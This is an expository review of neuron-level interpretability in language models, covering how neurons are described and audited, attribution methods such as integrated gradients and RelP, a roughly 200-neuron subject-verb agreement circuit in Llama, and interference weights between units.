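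This answers part of Huang's criticism, because a description unrelated to what the neuron does in the model would repair nothing. But it tests only one neuron at a time, in a model that otherwise runs normally. In a circuit explanation, the descriptions have to replace many neurons at once, and their errors could reinforce each other. If each of five steps in a chain kept 73% of the effect that reached it, about 21% would remain. Real errors may partly cancel or matter less than this, so the calculation is only a reason to measure the combined error.

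In the third test, a model used the description to write texts that would fire the neuron. Some of these fired it more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This is the best of the three answers to Bolukbasi's illusion, because a description that captured only an accident of the corpus would be unlikely to help a model write such texts. The test shows that the described content is enough to fire the neuron, but it doesn't rule out other triggers, because a model writing about Colorado would never try text about tornadoes.

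All three results are best for strong firings. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their downstream influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and that descriptions are also most precise there. This helps interpretability, since the firings that are easiest to describe would then be the ones that matter most. But about 94% of a neuron's activations lie between those two limits, and descriptions are much less informative about them.

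### Reading a neuron by what it adds

A description of the inputs that activate a neuron can miss what the neuron contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron makes the same contribution in both cases, but someone going by the topics of the texts could easily call it polysemantic, since hacking and the Bible have little in common.

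To read the output vector directly, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Later layers transform whatever a neuron adds to the stream before the model chooses a word, and the J-lens estimates their average effect. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, in this case how much each number in the final stream would change after a small nudge to each number in the stream at layer $\ell$. Averaging it over many prompts and token positions gives a single matrix for each layer:

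$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial r^{(L)}}{\partial r^{(\ell)}}\right]$$

where $r^{(L)}$ is the stream after the last block. Multiplying an output vector by this matrix, and then by the matrix $W_U$ that turns the stream into logits, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$s = W_U \, J_\ell \, w_{\text{out}}$$

The neuron promotes the highest-scoring tokens when its activation is positive. The formula leaves out the model's final normalisation, which *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* places between the two multiplications in its definition.

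Which end of a neuron's token list to read depends on the sign of its activation. The gate of the "John" neuron is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector and promotes the tokens with the lowest scores. The tokens with the highest scores show a concept that the neuron could promote in principle but hardly ever does. A neuron can also have one concept at each end of the list, but it never adds both at once because its activation can't be both positive and negative.

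Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This helps with tracing circuits, because if a neuron's output usually carries one concept, a researcher who finds a connection from it to a later neuron can reasonably guess what passes along it. They also report that output vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers.

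The finding concerns only what neurons add, so it is narrower than "99% of neurons are monosemantic". The "John" neuron, for example, counts as adding one concept despite its unrelated inputs. The finding also depends on what the J-lens can detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that the lens works with single tokens, although many concepts take several to express. The review also describes the lens's readings as noisy in early layers and collapsing in late layers towards whatever the model is about to output. For a neuron that mainly opens another neuron's gate, without promoting any particular word, the lens might produce a meaningless or misleading list of tokens.

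Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the lens's noise to token positions whose derivatives corrupt the average. Their improved lens, J++, groups activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. In their evaluations, it found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. They present this as an early result, and nobody has yet repeated the 1% measurement with the new lens.

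A cruder way to read a neuron's output is to turn the neuron up and see what the model writes. The *Neuron Persona Library* turned each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. The model described itself as someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%. For example, it answered that it was a smallpox virus when neuron 271 of layer 7 was turned up.

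The project needed about 1.9 million replies, including retries, so running a causal experiment on every neuron of a small model is now practical. The results are harder to use. Each push starts at 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream, and the method reduces it only if the reply is incoherent. A neuron's normal contribution is one of thousands in its layer, so a push this large may have effects that never occur in ordinary use. The library uses a single prompt, and Claude Haiku wrote the labels, which nobody has checked. About a third of replies under strong pushes change just from being run in a different batch, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in reruns.

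### How many neurons do one thing?

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% more have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The model has about 3.3 million poles, so that last group would contain 66,000 to 131,000.

The 90% figure and OpenAI's 1.7% from 2023 come from different models, tools, ranges of activations and standards for success, so they don't show that neurons became readable in three years. OpenAI counted descriptions above a fixed score, while in Cammarata's audits, a pole passes if it has one main job. A neuron could pass the audit and still have a description that scores below 0.7. Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too seriously, and says he kept it because early readers felt unanchored without a number.

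An audit's results depend heavily on how far below a neuron's strongest activations it looks. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that activates more weakly for MAGA hats and people around Trump, and a *Titanic* neuron that activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. In his experience, including weak activations mostly adds related things like these and seldom makes a neuron unreadable. When he examined small samples more closely, looking only at strong activations, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

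Even a "strong" activation has no single definition. Suppose a pole reaches 10 on 1% of tokens for one reason, reaches 4 on another 5% for a different reason, and is otherwise inactive. An audit of activations above half the maximum will find only the first reason, while an audit of the top 3% of tokens will find both. Cammarata opposes a common standard and prefers to judge each neuron by its own natural range. This may suit exploratory work, but it makes the overall percentage hard for anyone else to reproduce.

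Goodfire's ablations suggest that removing a model's weak activations has little effect on average, but it could still have large effects on a few texts. An audit for a particular behaviour would need to check the activations that the behaviour depends on, whatever their size.

An auditor also has to judge what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. Cammarata thinks that such choices matter little. Some apparent extra jobs are also errors in the tools' analysis. A tool that examined only the preceding context made the *Titanic* neuron seem to have several unrelated jobs, until researchers noticed that the word "boat" often came next in those texts. The "John" neuron likewise seemed to have several jobs when judged by its input but only one when judged by its output.

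For circuits, Goodfire's modes are a better basis for counting than intuition about which topics belong together, because the modes follow the connections that a circuit would contain. They still require some judgement, since someone has to set the threshold at which two subcircuits count as similar. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study to test the 90% claim, which should help if they set the study's rules before looking at the neurons.

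### Superposition or recursive generalization

Cammarata is more interested in why particular jobs share a neuron than in how many do. If the cause is superposition, many other groupings would have worked about equally well, so knowing one of a neuron's jobs gives almost no clue to the rest. Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalization, in which a neuron repeatedly extends its job during training, each time to something closely related. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

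That last combination might look arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but the two accounts differ on how it developed. If Cammarata is right, copies of the model saved throughout training should show each new job growing out of an earlier one. He reports seeing this everywhere he has looked.

His strongest evidence comes from image models. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general, where the larger networks had neurons for particular kinds of car. The small networks' neurons didn't show the mixing of unrelated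 concepts that superposition would suggest.

Language models may be different, because many of the facts they store don't fall into a neat hierarchy, but some evidence from them supports the same conclusion. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) breaks the activations of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 into combinations of neurons that fire together. The same combinations recur across features with related meanings, forming a hierarchy that random sharing wouldn't produce. Because the study analyzes groups of neurons, it also gives some support to the view that single neurons are too small to study alone.

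Linsefors offers another argument against superposition in neurons. VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into separate parts, found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs performed many more operations than they have neurons, VPD should have found more parts, assuming it can detect them all.

Ruling out superposition would not by itself make neurons readable. As Bricken's team argued, neurons can be polysemantic without it, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, one with activations (1, 1) and the other with (1, −1). The directions are perpendicular, and there are no more concepts than neurons, so nothing is in superposition. Both neurons still respond to both concepts, so a researcher has to look at both neurons to tell which concept is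 present.

People may also see relationships between a neuron's jobs that aren't there. A resourceful person or language model can link almost any two topics, and recursive generalization allows long chains of links. A blind test would help. Raters could see a neuron's main job paired with either its own second job or one from another neuron, and guess which kind of pair it was. If they were right much more often than chance, the jobs would be related in a way that doesn't depend on hindsight.

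In mixture-of-experts models, a neuron may look selective only because a router decides which tokens its expert receives. If an expert receives mostly legal text, even a neuron that fires on nearly everything will have strong activations mostly on legal text. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's.

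They haven't run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. The objection also doesn't apply to Cammarata's 90%, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model. For someone tracing a circuit, it may not matter much whether the neuron or the router does the sorting, as long as the explanation includes the router.

A neuron's related jobs are easier to describe than unrelated ones, but they don't always make a circuit easier to follow. The neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" adds the same vector in both cases, so later layers need other information to tell the two cases apart. A connection between two neurons with two modes each could represent four different interactions, far fewer than the 25 that worried Olah and colleagues in 2020. If each neuron has one mode, there is only one possible interaction. If a circuit of 200 poles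 had the same mix as Cammarata's audits, about 14 would have two related jobs, and between four and eight would have no explanation yet.

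## Finding the neurons that take part in a behaviour

A circuit of 200 neurons would take little work to study, but researchers first have to find those 200 among nearly half a million. The number of neurons they need to find depends on the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain. Predicting the next token of ordinary text takes far more neurons than choosing between "is" and "are".

### How many neurons one prediction needs

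Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs for ordinary text. In every layer and on every token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in the experts the router chose and set the rest to zero. Keeping only 320 of the 4,096 neurons raised the loss by 2.9%.

If a model's loss were 2.0, a 2.9% rise would lower the probability it typically gives the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. That change is small, but it is an average, and the loss would rise by just as much if 99 tokens out of 100 were unaffected and the probability of the other one fell by a factor of about 330.

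Reasoning seems to have declined more than the model's capabilities did on average. Tigges and colleagues call the overall effect on capabilities modest, but part of their paper is about restoring reasoning by bringing back "double-negative" activations. These are presumably activations in which a neuron's gate and up sums are both negative. They are usually small, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations would discard nearly all of them.

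*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* gives a clearer example of negative values that matter. A pre-activation is the sum a neuron computes before its nonlinearity. The researchers set only the negative pre-activations to zero in a small group of neurons, and the model's scores on two grammar tests dropped sharply. They then did the same to many more neurons outside this group, enough to make the model's overall predictions equally bad. Grammar was largely unaffected, while other abilities declined more. Two ablations with the same effect on average loss can therefore damage different abilities.

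The 320 neurons also don't include the shared expert, a small MLP in each layer that processes every token whatever the router decides. Tigges and colleagues didn't ablate any of it. inneratom-ai calculate that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons if the shared expert is counted, which implies that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons. When they ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%.

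inneratom-ai, who write under a pseudonym and posted their results on the forum LessWrong on 28 November 2026, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense and six were mixtures of experts. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs on each token is about twenty times higher. The last column below adjusts for the different ranges of size, assuming steady growth within each family.

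| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per tenfold increase in parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 4.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 3.8× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 2.7× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.8× |

The number of neurons needed grows with model size in every family, though more slowly than the number of parameters and at very different rates between families. Part of the growth may come from the test, because larger models start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller allowance. The counts are also upper limits, because ranking neurons by activation ignores the lengths of their output vectors and whether later layers use their outputs. With a better ranking, fewer neurons might be enough.

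Older work partly supports the falling share. *Finding neurons in a haystack* (2023) reports that representations become sparser on average as models grow, although individual features vary a lot. *Neurons in Large Language Models*, by Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, found that many early-layer neurons in OPT, an older family with up to 66 billion parameters, never fired on a large and varied collection of text. *Beyond Benchmarks*, by Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025), found that newer mixture-of-experts models use a smaller share of their neurons than earlier ones, but it compared generations rather than sizes. None of these studies counted the neurons needed to keep the loss within a fixed limit, so the evidence that this number rises still comes from one pseudonymous post. The post's arithmetic is at least consistent, since a 36-fold increase in total neurons and a drop in the share needed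 from 37.9% to 21.5% give a roughly twentyfold increase in the number needed.

Goodfire's figure probably shouldn't be applied to dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back*, a comparison of twelve models, found that individual units tend to be cleaner in mixtures of experts than in dense models, and cleanest in the models that use the fewest experts at once. Someone tracing circuits in Llama or Gemma should expect less clean units than those in the model Tigges and colleagues measured.

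### Turning a behaviour into a number

A model that continues "The parents" with "are" uses its neurons for many things besides grammar. They help it recognise that the text is English, that a verb is likely and that the topic is family. To find only those that matter for agreement, researchers need a number that depends on agreement and on little else. Arora and colleagues use the logit difference:

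$$m(x) = \mathrm{logit}_{y}(x) - \mathrm{logit}_{y'}(x)$$

where $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the correct form of the verb and $y'$ is the other form. A difference of 4 means that the model considers "are" about 55 times as probable as "is". A neuron that only makes verbs in general more likely raises both logits about equally, so it has little effect on the difference.

The next step is to run the model with only a chosen set of neurons working normally. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation, which sets all the others to their averages over a dataset. If $V$ is the set of neurons in the circuit $C$, the output of the circuit is

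$$C(x) = M\big(x;\ \mathrm{do}(v = \mathbb{E}_{d}[v(d)])\ \text{for every neuron } v \notin V\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $\mathbb{E}_d$ is an average over the dataset, and "do" means that the researcher sets the value directly. The attention layers and the neurons in $V$ still run, but those neurons may receive unusual inputs because the values of other neurons have changed.

Two scores compare the circuit with the whole model. Write $m(M)$ for the logit difference of the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ for the difference with every neuron ablated, $m(C)$ for the difference with only the circuit working, and $m(\overline{C})$ for the difference with everything except the circuit working. Each is an average over the test sentences. Then

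$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name. Here is how "The parents" might work out for one circuit, with invented logits:

| What is working | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Difference |
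| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole model | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| No neurons | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Only the circuit | 13.5 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Everything except the circuit | 10 | 10.5 | −0.5 |

Faithfulness is (3.5 + 1) / (4 + 1), or 0.9, and completeness is (−0.5 + 1) / (4 + 1), or 0.1. The circuit accounts for most of the preference for "are", and little of that preference remains without it.

Either score can mislead without the other. For example, a model may have two groups of neurons that can each detect whether the subject is singular or plural. A circuit containing only one group could be perfectly faithful, but ablating it would change little because the other group would still detect the number, and the completeness score would show that the circuit had missed something. Both scores are also ratios of averages, so a circuit that fails badly on a few sentences can still score well overall.

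The logit difference is a lenient measure, because a circuit can score well while getting the probabilities of every word except the two being compared badly wrong. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test that compares the whole distribution of next-token probabilities before and after ablation. This suits a search for behaviours that aren't known in advance. For a question about one contrast, such as singular versus plural, the logit difference is easier to interpret.

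### Scoring every neuron with gradients

The obvious way to rank neurons is to ablate each one in turn and measure how much the logit difference changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 two-word sentence beginnings, this would take about 275 million runs of the model, one for each neuron at each position in each beginning. It would also miss neurons that matter only in combination.

Gradients are a much cheaper way to estimate these effects. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, starts from the output and works back through the layers. In one go, it gives the derivative of the logit difference with respect to every neuron's activation, meaning how fast the difference would change if that activation changed slightly. To turn this into an estimate of what a neuron contributed, researchers need to know how far its activation moved. They compare the sentence $x$ with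 a counterfactual $x'$, in this case "The parent", and multiply:

$$\text{estimate}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}, \qquad \Delta v = v(x) - v(x')$$

If a neuron fires equally on both sentences, $\Delta v$ is zero and so is its score. This removes many neurons that respond to "The" or to the topic of families.

However, a derivative describes only a neuron's effect near its current activation. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 on "The parent" and 4 on "The parents". If raising it from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the logit difference and raising it further adds nothing, the neuron contributes 1. But the derivative at 4 is zero, so the estimated contribution is also zero.

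Integrated gradients avoids this by taking the derivative at several points between the two activations and averaging. For $n$ points,

$$\mathrm{IG}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{\,v \,=\, v(x') + \frac{i}{n}\Delta v}$$

With ten points, the method tests the imaginary neuron at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and so on up to 4. The derivative is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. This is much closer to the true contribution of 1, and the remaining error comes from using so few points. Each point needs its own backward pass, so more precision takes more compute.

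Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed integrated gradients in 2017 to attribute a network's output to its inputs, and people have since adapted it to internal units in several ways. The formula above treats a neuron as an input. Another version, conductance, gradually changes the real input and tracks how the neuron responds. Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled version, but they followed an earlier study of agreement and used the simpler formula above, with ten backward passes.

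### RelP: one backward pass

Arora and colleagues prefer RelP, a method they developed at about the same time as Jafari and colleagues, who published it in 2025. RelP makes the model behave almost linearly during the backward pass. A linear function has the same derivative everywhere, so RelP can use one point instead of averaging over many.

The method runs the model normally and records every activation. Then, for the backward pass only, it treats certain parts of the calculation as constants, fixed at the values they had on this particular sentence:

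| Operation | Calculation | Part that RelP freezes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMSNorm, which rescales the stream before a layer reads it | $x_i / \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$ | The denominator |
| SiLU, in the neuron's gate | $g\,\sigma(g)$ | $\sigma(g)$ |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$ | The attention pattern $A_{qk}$ |

The remaining operations are addition and multiplication by constants, except in gated neurons. A gated neuron multiplies its gate sum by its up sum, and both depend on the stream. RelP handles these products with the half rule, which halves the gradient passing through them.

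The neuron with a gate sum of 3 and an up sum of 2, whose activation is 5.72, shows why. Multiplying each sum by its derivative gives 5.72, so the two attributions total 11.43, twice the activation. Halving each to 2.86 makes the total correct. Without the half rule, the score would double at every gated MLP along a path, so a path through ten of them would score about 1,000 times too high.

RelP's score for a neuron is then

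$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

where $m_{\text{frozen}}$ is the logit difference of the partly frozen model. The half rule makes the scores add up to the quantity they explain when the baseline is zero. Researchers call this property completeness too, although it has nothing to do with a circuit's completeness score.

Freezing also makes RelP miss some effects. A neuron may matter because it changes which word an attention head attends to, but RelP holds the attention pattern constant and so omits this effect. It also omits a neuron's effect on the overall size of the stream. Arora and colleagues can tolerate these errors because they use the frozen model only to rank neurons, and measure faithfulness and completeness by ablating neurons in the original model. A poor ranking would therefore lead to a larger circuit or a worse score, but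 not to a good score for the wrong neurons, at least on the sentences tested.

All these rankings are also limited because they estimate one neuron's effect at a time, while the final circuit keeps or removes hundreds. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, an informal study of Gemma 2 2B, chose neurons by their gradients and found that the effects levelled off as more were changed, because of nonlinearities, normalisation and compensation by later layers. Adding up the scores of 200 neurons therefore won't reliably predict the effect of ablating them together, which has to be tested directly.

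RelP's advantage seems to depend on the size of the units, with clearer gains for neurons than for larger components. Arora and colleagues also tried it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods for finding circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers. The benchmark's main error measure is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across different circuit sizes. On Llama 3.1, RelP's error averaged 0.08 over five tasks, compared with 0.74 for random selection. A simpler method that uses an ordinary gradient also averaged 0.08, and a version with integrated gradients averaged 0.10. RelP was therefore about as good as the best existing method for these large components.

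### Subject-verb agreement in Llama

Arora and colleagues presented their main experiments at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They used four kinds of sentence from an existing benchmark. Each pair changes the number of the noun that the verb has to agree with:

| Type | Sentence and verb | Counterfactual and verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
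| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

For each type, they averaged every neuron's attribution over 300 training pairs and took the neurons with the highest scores. They then measured the faithfulness and completeness of circuits of many sizes on 40 held-out pairs. Averaging works here because every sentence of a type has the same structure, so the subject is always at the same position. In ordinary text, "the neuron at position 2" would mean something different in every sentence.

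The first comparison, which used integrated gradients, produced the hundredfold gap in circuit size between neuron activations and MLP output coordinates. The gap seems to arise because a few neuron activations had very high attribution scores, so a small number of them reached the same total effect as many more output coordinates. The important neuron activations were also spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, whereas the important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

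Neurons still did somewhat worse than SAE features at this stage. The features came from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with eight times as many features as their input vectors have dimensions. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP closed the gap between neurons and the SAEs trained on MLP outputs. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and finding them took one backward pass instead of ten. RelP helped those SAEs only slightly and didn't help the SAEs trained on the residual stream, so integrated gradients had hurt the results for neurons more than for features.

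If anything, the comparison favoured the SAEs, because a circuit of features could include an SAE's reconstruction error as a node. Nobody can interpret that error, and neurons don't have one, so a feature circuit that includes it is less fully explained than a neuron circuit of the same size and faithfulness. But the test measures only how few units a circuit needs, not how easy the 200 neurons and the equivalent features are to understand.

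For most behaviours, nobody can write a second text that differs from the first in exactly one respect, so Arora and colleagues repeated the experiments without giving the attribution methods the counterfactual sentences. They measured each activation from zero, so $\Delta v$ became $v(x)$. A neuron that fires at 5 on both "parents" and "parent", with a derivative of 0.1, scores 0 in the paired version but 0.5 in this one. Despite the extra noise, the circuits required were still considerably smaller with neuron activations than with the alternatives, and still contained fewer neurons with RelP than with integrated gradients. Both findings also held when they ablated neurons to zero instead of to their averages.

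This is encouraging for messier behaviours, but the sentences still came from the same templates, and the evaluation compared the same two verb forms. Someone who doesn't know which contrast to measure would need a different metric.

The team also ran the paired test on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. In both, neuron activations gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs did, by a factor of about 100 in the smaller model, and these circuits were close in size to those from the SAEs. Increasing the smaller model's SAEs from about 16,000 to 65,000 features made little difference. The result is therefore not specific to Llama, but these models are all dense and have under 10 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that agreement still takes about 200 neurons in a model ten times larger.

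### Why 200 neurons are enough, and for what

Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons can't be compared directly with the count for the smallest model in inneratom-ai's table, which needs about 14,000 neurons for each token even though it is much smaller than Llama. inneratom-ai require the model to predict every next token nearly as well as before, while Arora and colleagues require it only to prefer one verb form to another. Arora and colleagues also use mean ablation, which lets every other neuron go on contributing its average activation, and that average can carry whatever the sentences have in common. inneratom-ai set the neurons they remove to zero. Llama's attention heads also all keep running and are not included in the count. The 200 neurons are therefore the ones that distinguish singular from plural while the rest of the model still contributes.

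Arora and colleagues examined a larger circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the word after it, the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and concerned whether the noun was singular or plural. For example, neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons were mostly in the final layers and concerned the verb. Neuron 11158 in layer 30 had the highest score there, 0.52. It fires positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

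This arrangement is sensible, and the researchers didn't impose it. But readers may still have to work out what a neuron's label means. Transluce's automated description of neuron 12056 in layer 19, the highest-scoring neuron at the subject, links its positive pole to the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and its negative pole to "direct references to objects or concepts". The team had to look at the texts themselves to see that the negative pole fires on plural subjects in English. They knew they were looking for grammatical number, which made the pattern easier to spot but may also have made them more likely to see it where it didn't exist.

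Agreement is about as easy a case as one could choose, because the answer depends on a single distinction, a sentence has only two candidate verbs, and the test sentences follow the same templates as the training ones. Recalling facts seems harder. Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Architecture may matter too. In *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026), ablating the most important 1% of MLP neurons cut a dense model's recall of relations between things by about 96%, but a mixture-of-experts model's by only about 35%. Knowledge was thus spread more widely in the mixture-of-experts model, even though its design is sparser. A model that needs few neurons on each token, as Goodfire's does, may therefore still depend on many neurons for a given behaviour.

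Some behaviours may not depend on a small set of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* left many prompts unexplained, and suggests that its search may have missed the neurons or that the computations may not be sparse in neurons. Attribution always returns a top 200, so only the ablation scores can show whether those neurons account for the behaviour.

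A list of the neurons that take part in a behaviour doesn't explain how they produce it. For "The secretaries near the cars", the list includes neurons that respond to the plural subject and, three words later, neurons that favour a plural verb. It leaves out the attention heads that carry the subject's number past "cars", and it doesn't show which of the early neurons the late ones depend on. Explaining how "secretaries" leads to "have" requires scores for the connections, which RelP can also provide. Arora and colleagues add that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

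## Tracing the connections between neurons

Researchers can calculate from a model's weights alone how closely one neuron's output matches the input that a later neuron responds to. They can also run the model on a text and measure how much the earlier neuron affected the later one. The two results can differ so much that a connection that looks strong in the weights has no effect on any real text, or one that looks modest determines the model's answer.

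### Fixed weights and measured effects

The fixed connection between two neurons consists of two virtual weights, one for the later neuron's gate sum and one for its up sum. For an earlier neuron $s$ and a later neuron $t$,

$$G_{s \to t} = w_{\text{gate}}^{\,t} \cdot w_{\text{out}}^{\,s}, \qquad U_{s \to t} = w_{\text{up}}^{\,t} \cdot w_{\text{out}}^{\,s}$$

Imagine a stream with only two dimensions. Neuron A has the output vector (1, 2), and a later neuron B has the gate vector (1, 1) and the up vector (2, −0.5). Then $G$ is 1 + 2 = 3 and $U$ is 2 − 1 = 1, so each unit of A's activation adds 3 to B's gate sum and 1 to its up sum. (Real models rescale the stream before each MLP reads it, which multiplies both numbers by a factor that depends on the text.)

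How much A affects B also depends on how strongly A fires and on what the rest of the stream contributes:

| Situation | A's activation | Gate and up sums from the rest of the stream | B's activation | B's activation without A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A opens B's gate | 1 | 0 and 1 | 5.72 | 0 |
| Something else keeps the gate shut | 1 | −6 and 1 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| B fires for another reason | 0 | 3 and 2 | 5.72 | 5.72 |

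The weights are the same in all three rows, but A has a large effect on B only in the first.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed that connections between transcoder units split cleanly into a part that is the same for every input and a part that depends on the input. Connections between gated neurons don't split as cleanly, because each neuron multiplies its two sums.

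### Large weights that never matter

Suppose A fires only on Korean text and B only on the names of American states. The weight of 3 between them would still be there, but it would almost never have an effect, so training would do little to remove it. Many such overlaps are unavoidable because there are far more neurons than dimensions in the stream. Researchers call such connections interference weights.

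In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it worsens the prediction.

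Both ends of this connection are tokens, which need no interpretation, so the result shows that even perfectly readable units can have misleading weights between them. The tiny model has 16 vocabulary tokens per dimension of its residual stream, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has 112 neurons per dimension, so Llama's neurons probably have at least as much interference.

Turner and colleagues measured each weight in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and it was harmful. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moved the correct "E" up to second.

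Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so a researcher can't separate them with a size threshold. Size isn't always misleading, though. The largest weights from one unit for Chinese text are very helpful, and they promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

The results for the whole model are mixed. It expands into about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, transcoder units and outputs. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.33, but many of the remaining weights are useful. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

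They suspect that a better choice of units would leave fewer connections to explain. They reasoned that neurons tend to be polysemantic, so they used transcoder units for the MLP. Repeating the analysis with neurons would be a good test of whether readable units also have sparser connections. But measuring helpfulness for every weight took too much compute even in this model, and would be infeasible for the hundred billion pairs of neurons in Llama.

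A filter that takes less computation is to check whether two units are ever active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found that many virtual weights between learned features went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they connect never fired on the same token. Applying this filter to gated neurons requires a threshold, since their activations are rarely exactly zero.

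In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied very small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions. They trained two copies from different random starting points and compared the weights. The useful weights were large in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This helps show what interference is, but comparing two large language models this way would require matching their neurons first.

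Ignoring interference could also be a mistake for some purposes. Interference weights are real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail. Researchers could leave them out when studying how a model normally produces an answer, but probably shouldn't when looking for ways to break it. Olah, Turner and Conerly think that analysing a whole model from its weights may depend on being able to ignore interference. They say that avoiding it was their main reason for studying circuits one prompt at a time.

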